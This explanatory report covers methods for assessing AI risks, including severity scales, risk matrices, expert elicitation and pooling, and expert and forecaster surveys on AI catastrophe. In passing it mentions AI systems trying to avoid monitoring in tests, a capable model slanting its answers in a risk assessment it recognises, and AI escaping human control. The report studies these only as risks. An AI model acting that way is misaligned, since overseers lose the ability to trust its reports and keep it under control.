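The 2025 register does not give the formula for combining the seven dimensions. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government explains that the most severe consequences drive the overall score. A rule close to "take the highest" has the advantage of needing only the order of the levels, with no arithmetic on them. But it ignores breadth, so a scenario that scores 5 on one dimension and 0 on the rest could match one that scores 5 on all seven. The score can also change a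 lot when officials reassess one dimension. The failure of water infrastructure moved from the lowest impact level in the 2025 edition to the highest in 2026 because further analysis found much greater effects on essential services.

Harm to institutions fits this scale badly. Democracy is not one of its seven dimensions, so an assessor would have to express damage to elections through public outrage, security or international standing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released an internal method note for the classified assessment behind the register. According to the note, a risk that scores 0 in several impact categories is unlikely to be included. A slow loss of public trust causes no deaths, evacuations or water shortages, so it could fail this test however serious it was.

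The government now keeps slow risks off the public scale. It classes climate change, antibiotic resistance and the effects of AI as "chronic" risks and assesses them by a separate method, on the grounds that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for them. Of the risks on the minister's list, the hospital attack would appear in the register, but the job losses and the loss of trust probably would not. The internal note describes an earlier way to include such risks, by writing the scenario as an increase over a stated period. Someone assessing AI risks could, for example, write a scenario in which unemployment rises by five percentage points within three years.

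### Averaging the levels

Saeri and colleagues report each risk's mean severity on a scale from 1 to 5, but the levels are ordinal, so the distances between them have no meaning. The rubric's anchors show how misleading an average can be.

Suppose one risk is certain to cause level-3 harm, and another has an even chance of causing level-1 or level-5 harm. Both average 3. By the anchors for physical harm, the first risk means at most 99 casualties. The second could cause minor injuries at most or more than a million deaths, so its expected toll is more than 500,000 deaths. Two risks with the same average level can therefore differ more than 5,000-fold in expected deaths.

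The order can also reverse. If the second risk had a 30 percent chance of level 5 and a 70 percent chance of level 1, its average would be 2.2. It would rank well below the certain level-3 harm, even though its expected toll would still exceed 300,000 deaths.

Severity scales that cover a huge range have to use levels that grow by multiplication, so averaging the level numbers gives rare disasters much too little weight. On the British scale, each step up in economic cost multiplies the loss by ten. If a £1 million loss and a £10 billion loss are equally likely, the average level is 3, which begins at £100 million, but the expected loss is about £5 billion. The gap arises because averaging the levels amounts to averaging the number of zeros in the losses.

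Saeri and colleagues avoided the worst of this by collecting a full distribution from each expert and reporting the chance of catastrophe separately from mean severity. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe are 21.5 and 16.6 percent. The UK register gives less detail when it groups sensitive risks. For example, its chart shows cyberattacks on infrastructure as a single point, which averages the impact and likelihood scores of several scenarios.

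### When risk matrices rank risks wrongly

That chart is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Companies use these matrices widely. According to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, engineers assessing the risks of drilling a well list what could go wrong, estimate the cost and probability of each outcome (for example, a 40 percent chance of losing $1 million to $5 million), place each outcome in a cell and rank the results. The most common size is five rows by five columns, and colours from green to red usually mark each cell's priority.

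*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Tony Cox, compared the rankings these grids produce with a numerical measure of risk, probability multiplied by loss. Cox found that typical matrices have poor resolution. They may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, as Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) recounts. They can also give the same rating to very different risks, which Cox called "range compression". In the UK register, for example, a 5 percent chance of 41 deaths and a 25 percent chance of 200 deaths fall in the same cell, although the expected tolls are about 2 and 50.

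Cox also found that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. The simplest example has four cells. Suppose a company calls a probability high if it is above 50 percent, and a loss high if it is above £50 million. A risk is red if both are high and amber if only one is. The rest are green.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small fraud | 65% | £10 million | £6.5 million | Amber |
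| Occasional data theft | 40% | £35 million | £14 million | Green |
| Rare system failure | 10% | £65 million | £6.5 million | Amber |

The company would address the fraud and the system failure first, although the data theft has more than twice the expected loss of either. The ranking fails because probability falls as loss rises. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when risks follow that pattern. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that the pattern is quite common because many situations mix frequent small harms with rare large ones. A list of AI risks that runs from everyday scams to an escaped AI system has the same mix.

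Cox then proposed weak consistency as a modest requirement for a useful matrix. Every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Designers therefore need amber cells between the red and green ones. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, some risks just on the green side would be larger than some just on the red side. The small grid above passes this test, since all of its red risks have expected losses above £25 million and none of its green risks do. It still puts the data theft in the wrong place, because weak consistency does not constrain how amber risks compare with the others.

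Practitioners have defended the matrix, though they mostly accept the mathematics. Talbot (2018) agrees that matrices can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased, but finds them effective for presenting data and for getting quick results from a well-run workshop. In another article, Talbot compares Cox's analysis to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which is accurate but does not show how people use the drug. On this view, people who use a matrix bring knowledge to it that a study of its cells alone leaves out.

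This is a reasonable defence of the matrix as an aid to discussion, and it covers part of what the UK government does. According to the internal note that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, officials use the colours to decide which risks probably need their own plan and which they can handle through general preparations. A mistake between neighbouring cells may do little harm there. But the defence depends on users knowing enough to notice when the matrix is wrong. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) observes that people praise matrices most when they have little or no data. That is usually the situation with extreme AI risks, because there is no record of past cases to check the colours against.

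### What a better scale would need

Someone would have to test whether the entries in each row are equally severe. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to agree on the anchors. It could begin by asking how many deaths would be as bad as an authoritarian takeover of a country of 50 million people, and how large a financial loss would be as bad as those deaths. Researchers could then ask people to compare the takeover directly with a financial loss, and check whether the three answers are consistent.

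The answers would vary widely, and the researchers should publish the spread. Suppose the middle half of respondents equated the takeover with between 20,000 and 2 million deaths. That range crosses from level 4 into level 5 on the Delphi rubric, so a single anchor would overstate their agreement. Some respondents would refuse to name any number, perhaps because they regard the two harms as on a par, and the scale should record those refusals too. AI experts have no special authority on how much different harms matter, so the panel should include members of the public.

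The results should show each column separately. An assessor could report the hospital attack at level 4 for deaths and level 1 for democratic norms, and the loss of public trust at level 1 for deaths and level 4 for democratic norms. Readers can then compare the two risks within each column without accepting any exchange rate between columns. They can also see the reason for a change, as with the British water risk, where the guide cited essential services. A minister who wants a total can apply weights afterwards, and others can dispute those weights.

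Gaps and overlaps are easier to fix. Each level should begin where the last one ends. The scale should also state whether a loss refers to one event or to a fixed period, and whether it includes damage that would have happened without AI. At the top, it needs separate levels for 1 million, 10 million and 100 million deaths.

For deaths and money, though, assessors could often do without severity levels. Both already have units, so experts could give a probability for each range of deaths or dollars, and anyone could calculate an expected loss from their answers without averaging level numbers. Democratic norms and privacy have no such unit, so assessors still need levels for them, with descriptions specific enough that two assessors would place the same event at the same level.

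## Expert elicitation: procedures, scoring and known failures

A severity scale defines levels of harm, but an assessor still needs a probability for each level. For floods, assessors can estimate these probabilities largely from records. Nobody has records of an AI system escaping control, so assessors turn to experts. In expert elicitation, experts follow a set procedure to give a numerical estimate of an uncertain quantity and state how unsure they are.

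Expert elicitation needs a procedure because knowing a subject does not make someone good at judging probabilities. The University of Cambridge's *Experts Only* reports William Sutherland and Mark Burgman's argument that highly regarded experts are routinely no better than novices at making judgements. Sutherland and Burgman want policymakers to examine expert estimates as critically as they would data.

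### Four procedures

The Delphi method collects experts' judgments separately, in rounds. For example, a coordinator might ask twelve economists what share of a country's jobs AI will eliminate by 2031. They answer anonymously. The coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons for them, and each economist may then revise. After two or three rounds, the coordinator takes a statistic such as the median as the group's answer. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But an economist who sees a group median of 4 percent may move towards it just to avoid standing out, so a narrower spread in the last round does not prove that the economists learned anything. Zommers and colleagues also note that the traditional method does not train experts in probability.

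The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings about six to ten experts together with a trained facilitator. After some training, each expert privately describes a probability distribution, usually by giving a median and a few other values. The facilitator shows everyone the results, and the experts explain their differences. They then agree on one distribution, which should describe what a "rational impartial observer" would think after hearing the whole discussion. It need not match any expert's own view, and such an observer would give some weight to a view that most of the experts reject. SHELF depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to stop confident speakers from dominating the discussion. The IPCC's 2019 report on land combined features of SHELF and Delphi.

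The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi in which experts discuss their estimates but don't have to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. Experts make their own estimates, discuss them as a group, and revise them privately, and then the analyst combines the revised figures. For each quantity, an expert gives, in this order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The order is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Analysts can then rescale every expert's range to the same confidence level. If an expert is 60 percent confident in a range of 10 to 30 around a best guess of 20, stretching the range in proportion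 gives 5 to 35 at 90 percent.

Group discussion can make experts more consistent but also more uncertain. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* reports this result from elicitations about risks to coastal bays in New Zealand.

Unlike the other three, Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts. They answer two sets of questions, usually without consulting each other. The target questions are the ones the assessor cares about. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. An expert's results on the calibration questions determine how much their answers to the target questions count.

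Good calibration questions are hard to find. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer questions that ask experts for predictions within their own subject. In their example, an analyst asks in November about vaccination figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. The questions should make experts reason about uncertainty rather than recall facts. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 for a typical workshop.

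### How the classical model scores an expert

For each question, the expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. These values create four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers should fall in them. Call these expected shares *p* and the actual shares *s*. The gap between them is

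I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

which is zero when the shares match. With *M* questions, the quantity 2*M* × I(s, p) follows a known curve, at least approximately, if the expert's probabilities are right. (The curve is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near zero means that luck is a poor excuse.

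An expert could score well by always giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes a background range that covers every expert's answers, usually with a margin of 10 percent at each end, and calculates the fraction of that range taken up by each of the expert's four intervals. The information score uses the same formula as the gap above, with 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent in place of *s* and these four fractions in place of *p*. It is higher when the expert puts most of the probability in a small part of the range. The analyst then averages the scores over all the questions.

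An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Suppose three experts, Ada, Ben and Cara, answer ten questions about percentages, such as the share of a country's hospitals that reported a ransomware attack last year. The background range is 0 to 100. To simplify the arithmetic, assume each expert is equally informative on every question.

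| Expert | Typical answer | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Ben | 40, 50, 60 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Cara | 48, 50, 52 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.58 | 0.005 | 0% |

Six of the ten true answers fell outside Cara's ranges, when only one would be expected if she were well calibrated. Her two outer intervals each contribute 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or 0.538, to the gap, and her two inner ones each contribute 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or −0.162. The total is 0.751, which multiplied by 20 gives 15.0. A well-calibrated expert would reach that figure only about twice in a thousand tries. Cara's information score is the highest of the three, but it cannot offset her poor calibration. With a cut-off of 0.05 she gets no weight, and without one she would get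 about 0.5%.

Ada and Ben get equal weight because Ada's better calibration offsets Ben's ranges being half as wide. The difference in their calibration may not mean much. With ten questions the best possible score is 0.83, because a perfect match would require half an answer to fall in some intervals. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who had the same counts as Ada and Ben but gave the same ranges as each other. The second expert's medians were exactly right four times, and the method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower interval, so better guesses led to the lower score. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences, but the weights still depend on them.

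Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score. This can exclude nearly all the experts. Experts with zero weight still have some influence because their answers help to set the background range.

### Pooling: four answers from the same three experts

After choosing the weights, the analyst can still average the estimates in more than one way. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cara now estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attack will close a third of a country's hospitals for a week within five years. Ada says 10 percent, Ben 1 percent and Cara 0.01 percent.

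A linear pool is the ordinary weighted average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. (A real study would need calibration questions of the same yes-or-no kind, so the performance weights here only illustrate the arithmetic.)

| | Equal weights | Performance weights |
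|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.48% | 3.2% |

The same three opinions can give anything from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 18, depending on the method used. A minister who saw only one of these figures would not know how much the choice of method had affected it.

For rare events, the highest estimate dominates the linear pool. If Cara lowered her figure to one in a million, the equal-weight result would still be 3.7 percent. The logarithmic result would drop to 0.10 percent, and if she said zero it would be zero, whatever the others thought. The logarithmic pool has the advantage of being what statisticians call "externally Bayesian". If the experts all learn of new evidence and agree on what it implies, the result is the same whether they update before or after the analyst pools their answers. The linear pool lacks this property, but it is probably the safer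 default for a possible catastrophe, because one dismissive expert cannot cancel everyone else's warning. Its drawback is that one alarmed expert among three can keep the pooled estimate above 3 percent. Publishing the individual answers lets readers see when one expert has pulled the result down or kept it high.

A third method, averaging the experts' percentiles, is common but performs badly. The group's 5th percentile, for example, is the mean of the individual 5th percentiles. Suppose one expert gives 5, 15 and 25 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and another gives 40, 50 and 60. Averaging the percentiles gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, so the group's best guess falls in a gap that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the two distributions instead gives a 90% range of roughly 6 to 59, which preserves the disagreement. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert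 judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaged percentiles failed a standard calibration test in 18 of 33 studies.

### Does performance weighting work?

Combining experts' answers helps under either weighting system. Hanea and Nane found that 73 percent of 322 experts from professional studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. In a larger set of studies, only 6.7 percent of 222 combined answers, a third of which used equal weights, scored that low.

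The case for unequal weights is less clear. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, all from 2006 to 2015, but this test was easy because it used the same questions that analysts had used to set the weights. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the calibration questions and scores the result on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for every possible split and focused on those that used 80 percent of the questions to set the weights. Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Its typical advantage was a factor of 1.4, down from 3.4 in the easier test.

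The advantage of performance weighting came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about 75 percent as high. They scored higher overall because the test multiplies the two scores. An assessor of extreme risks may prefer wider ranges with better calibration, since a range that is slightly too narrow can leave out the disaster.

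Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance, and other researchers later found no significant difference across 40 studies. Cooke replied that removing single questions biases the test. In his example, one expert puts a coin's chance of heads at 0.8 and another puts it at 0.2. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and the pooled chance of tails is 0.5. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pooled chance of tails falls to 0.32, even though the missing toss was a tail. The same happens in reverse for each head, so the method looks bad on every toss. This is a convincing objection to the early tests, but Cooke invented the model and also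 co-wrote the most favourable recent tests of it.

Performance weights also seem to improve single best guesses. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) used a plain average of the experts' medians as their baseline. The median of the performance-weighted distribution improved on it by 43 percent, and the median of the equally weighted distribution by 29 percent. Averaging distributions instead of medians therefore produced two-thirds of the gain without performance weights.

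Most other choices in elicitation have had less testing. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the options and found that almost all of them lacked empirical evidence. A sensible assessor would publish the equally weighted result alongside any performance-weighted one.

### What climate experts revealed

Climate researchers have used elicitation to learn what individual experts believe, which the agreed wording of consensus reports can hide. For *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts*, Morgan and Keith (1995) interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists and asked them for a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's range at the time was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with no probability attached. Most of the scientists gave central estimates between about 2 and 4°C, but several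 thought the true value could lie outside the IPCC's range. One expected only about 0.3°C and was very sure of it. On most other questions, the scientists disagreed more than a reader of consensus reports would expect.

The interviews also show that pooling can hide where doubt comes from. Averaging all 16 distributions would have reduced the lone dissenter's view to a small bump at the low end. A reader of the average could not tell whether every scientist saw a slight chance of very little warming or one scientist was nearly certain of it. More research might narrow the doubt in the first case, whereas the second calls for a close look at one person's theory.

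In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked 43 scientists about five large changes, including the collapse of a major Atlantic current and the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, and let them give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Some of the ranges were very wide, but a cautious calculation still gave a probability of at least 16 percent that one or more of the five would be triggered by warming of 2 to 4°C above the level of 2000, and at least 56 percent for warming of more than 4°C. The IPCC's 2007 report had discussed such changes mostly one at a time, which made it hard to see that at least one of several uncertain events could be more likely than not to occur.

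Allowing ranges was a good choice. Millner, Calel and colleagues used a choice experiment in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty* to test whether climate scientists' beliefs about climate sensitivity behave like ordinary probabilities. A noticeable minority's beliefs did not, because their knowledge was too ambiguous to fit a single distribution. Climate sensitivity is one of the most studied numbers in climate science, so single probabilities for new AI risks probably leave out even more uncertainty.

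The classical model's best-known climate use concerns ice sheets. An early study had ten experts and eleven calibration questions, and its best-scoring combination gave weight to only two experts. It was one of the seven studies in which equal weights did better on Colson and Cooke's held-out questions. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues later used the model with 22 experts at workshops in the United States and Britain, in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). The experts' combined judgment was that, with 5°C of warming, ice sheets would most likely add about 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 5 percent chance of more than 178 centimetres. Including melting glaciers and the expansion of warmer water, the total could exceed two metres.

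The IPCC's 2013 report put the top of its "likely" range at just under one metre. Up to a third of the probability could lie outside that range, and the report did not specify how much lay far above it. An engineer designing a flood barrier needs to know that probability. Bamber and colleagues also found that experts had become less certain since 2013, because research had uncovered new ways for ice to collapse. AI assessors should therefore not count on more research to narrow their ranges.

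### When to use elicitation

In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), M. Granger Morgan, who led the 1995 interviews, argues that elicitation is neither cheap nor a substitute for research. He writes that it should build on the best available research, and that analysts should use it only when that research will still leave too much unknown for a timely decision.

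Morgan also warns that some topics have no experts, meaning people who know enough to make informed predictions. This is a bigger problem for some AI questions than for others. Many engineers know how often current systems try to avoid monitoring in tests, and could sensibly estimate the rate for the next version. It is much less clear that anyone knows enough to estimate the chance that AI escapes human control by 2050. Asking 500 people instead of 20 would make the average more stable, but it would not make the respondents better informed.

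### Why AI is a harder case

The classical model assumes that skill on the calibration questions carries over to the target questions, which is often doubtful for AI risks. An analyst can ask how many hospitals will report ransomware attacks next quarter, or how a new model will score on a public test, and check the answers soon afterwards. Doing well on such questions shows skill at forecasting ordinary events a few months ahead, but it may be weak evidence of skill at judging a failure with no precedent. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other, even though both tasks came from the same field.

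The questions also require knowledge from more than one profession. A hospital security manager knows which systems fail and how long repairs take, but may not know what the latest AI can do. An AI researcher often has the opposite gap. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that useful estimates require both kinds of knowledge, and that very few people have both. They suggested skilled general forecasters as a partial substitute, but doubted that such forecasters could handle highly technical questions. One remedy is to have security staff estimate the damage from a given kind of attack, and AI researchers estimate the chance that an AI system can carry it out. Someone still has to make sure that both groups mean the same attack.

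Answers about AI also become outdated quickly. Murray and colleagues found that a single risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from experts, and a developer could release a stronger system before they finish. Jackson and colleagues therefore propose updating estimates both on fixed dates and when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. Conditional questions also help, such as "how likely is this attack if criminals have a system that can solve task X?" The answer can remain valid when a new system is released, because the release changes only which condition applies, but it still becomes outdated if defences improve. The experts' weights may need updating too, since a good record on last year's systems does not guarantee insight into this year's.

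### Language models as substitute experts

Because experts are scarce, some researchers have asked AI language models for the estimates instead. Murray and colleagues gave one model five invented profiles of cybersecurity specialists, such as someone who leads simulated attacks on large companies. For each profile, the model analysed a technical task, estimated how much an AI able to do that task would help an attacker, and checked its answer for over- and underconfidence. The researchers then averaged the five estimates, weighting them equally.

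In the researchers' tests, the model's estimates rose with task difficulty and moved in sensible directions when the attacker was stronger or the defences were better. Its estimates for the same AI systems differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between two different sets of hacking tasks. Its trend and reasoning also closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

These results show that the estimates are coherent, which is necessary for accuracy but far from sufficient, since estimates can be consistently wrong. Agreement with one human group does not establish accuracy either, because the two groups differed and nobody knows which was nearer the truth. In a separate comparison of expected harm, the model rated it much less likely than the human experts did that success at hacking puzzles would carry over to real attacks. The model may well have been right, but the comparison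 could not show whether it was.

The five profiles also come from one model with one set of training data, so they probably share most of their errors. If the errors of any two profiles had a correlation of 0.9, averaging all five would reduce the error variance by only 8 percent, compared with 80 percent for five independent experts. Using models from different developers would help somewhat, though those models are trained on much of the same text.

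Jackson and colleagues describe further weaknesses. In one study, language models gave useful starting estimates for statistical models, but they favoured situations that are common in their training data and disagreed with one another. Using AI systems to assess the danger of AI systems is also circular, especially if a capable system can recognise the purpose of the exercise and slant its answers. And a minister may not accept a machine's estimate even where it is as good as a person's.

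The classical model offers a test that does not depend on human agreement. Researchers could give language models and human experts the same calibration questions and score them in the same way. The answers would have to become public only after the test, since a model may have memorised older ones. Language models can answer hundreds of questions, whereas a human panel may manage fifteen, so the models' scores would be far more reliable. The scores would still mostly measure skill at forecasting ordinary events, so good scores would support using language models for the well-documented steps of a hospital attack much more strongly than for loss of control.

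## Expert panels that have compared AI risks

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is probably the fullest comparison of AI risks by a single panel so far. The panel gave its top-ranked risk about a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Forecasters who answered similar-sounding questions gave less than 1 percent. A minister who reads both needs to know whether the two groups disagree about the risk or answered different questions.

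### Design of the Delphi study

Experts qualified if they had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The 272 who took part came from 37 countries, though 79 percent of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. About 45 percent worked at universities and 4 percent at companies that build the most advanced AI.

The experts gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Between rounds they saw charts of the panel's answers, other experts' anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments written by a language model. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they considered themselves knowledgeable about it, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

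The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue as they are and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared a specific budget would anchor people on a number whose meaning nobody knew. As a result, experts imagined different policies. One listed controls on computing power and compulsory testing before release. Another objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody cuts costs on nuclear safety.

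### Main results

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. Catastrophe meant the top level of the severity rubric, such as more than a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. These five risks had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations |
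|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

With mitigations, all 24 risks still had at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10 percent. Three of the five are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent).

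With mitigations, the panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals fell from about 17 percent to 9 percent, slightly below its estimate for inequality and unemployment. One expert's comment helps to explain this ranking. If a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion. The expert pointed out that the rubric counts such a loss as a catastrophe even if society as a whole is flourishing.

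### How the choice of summary changes the order

Competitive dynamics, the race to build and release AI quickly, ties for first on mean severity but comes fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe. Raters gave it less weight at the top severity level and more at the levels just below. The same data therefore support different lists, depending on the measure. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public page, names dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation as the most severe risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) used the chance of catastrophe instead and listed weapons and cyberattacks second.

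The ranking also depends on the scenario. Competitive dynamics drops from 16.6 to 7 percent when experts assume mitigations, while environmental harm, which is not among the five most severe risks under business as usual, becomes level with dangerous capabilities and weapons. A minister deciding what to do first might use the business-as-usual scenario, and one estimating which risks will remain after the affordable measures might use the mitigation scenario.

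A third ranking comes from a separate question, in which every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 percent and large-scale disinformation at 22.1 percent. If experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received votes from at most 12.5 percent of them, so even the top risk got only about twice as many votes as expected by chance.

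Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have reacted to vivid risks outside their own field, or may have cared about something the rubric does not fully capture. The second explanation fits one panellist's comment that overreliance "evolves silently" and is extremely hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. The climate assessors used reversibility as a criterion in 2007, but the Delphi rubric hardly measures it.

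The catastrophe figures are also easy to misread. The 21.5 percent figure is the average share of their 100 points that experts put on the top level, but MIT's *Severity & Concern*, a page of interactive charts, describes its bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", which sounds like a vote. If eight experts put 2 percent on catastrophe and two put 90 percent, the mean is 19.6 percent and the median is 2 percent. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about this top level, so a table of medians might look quite different.

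### Different raters for different risks

Each risk had its own group of raters, so a difference between two risks may come from a difference between the groups. Suppose worried experts give every risk a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and relaxed experts give every risk 10 percent. If 60 percent of the raters for dangerous capabilities are worried, and 35 percent of those for competitive dynamics, the averages are 22 and 17 percent. That is almost exactly the published gap, although no expert in the example rates either risk higher than the other. The intervals in the table do not account for this, since they show only how much the averages might vary with another sample of similar raters.

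The average panellist claimed knowledge of about eight of the 24 risks, so the groups of raters overlap, and many people must have rated both risks in any given pair. An analyst could compare two risks using only the people who rated both, which would remove the effect of some raters being generally more worried than others. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can run this check.

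It would not remove a second bias, the tendency people may have to worry most about the subject they chose to study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. If specialists in every field exaggerated equally, the ranking of risks would not change, but some may exaggerate more than others. The 34 raters of environmental harm may be unusually committed to their subject, or they may know more about it.

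The estimated effect of mitigations is more reliable because each expert answered for both scenarios. The fall in severity was statistically significant for all 24 risks, but its size is less certain. One panellist wondered how much bias contributed to a shift of "a round number like 5-10%", and the largest falls in the chance of catastrophe were about 8 to 10 percentage points.

The risks can still be compared even though the groups of raters differed, but small gaps between scores are unreliable. Dangerous capabilities probably belong above the six risks that scored under 10 percent. The order within the top five could easily change with another panel.

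### What forecasters have said

The best-known earlier comparison of experts and forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which published its results in 2023. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the organisers recruited 170 people, half of them specialists in various catastrophic risks and half "superforecasters", people with excellent records in short-term forecasting contests. The participants forecast alone, debated within their own group, and then debated in mixed groups before forecasting again. Most spent dozens of hours on it. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the 0.38 percent figure to represent superforecasters.

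Members of the same research group then brought together 22 people who already disagreed about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned side, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither side moved much towards the other. The organisers had chosen people for their disagreement, so the gap does not measure how far domain experts and superforecasters differ in general. The two sides were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, and the concerned side saw a 40 percent chance, so much of their dispute was about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

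The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Experts and superforecasters now almost agree on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work, assuming it arrives this century. The median is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

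The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 percent. If such an event does happen, both groups saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a rough probability for the next few years, which can stand beside the Delphi result:

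| Outcome | By | Who answered | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities alone (Saeri and colleagues) | 2030 | Experts, mean | 21.5% |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage from any AI-driven event (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2031 | Experts, medians | about 16% |
| The same event | 2031 | Superforecasters, medians | about 18% |
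| Over 10 percent of humanity dead because of AI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2030 | Experts, median | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |

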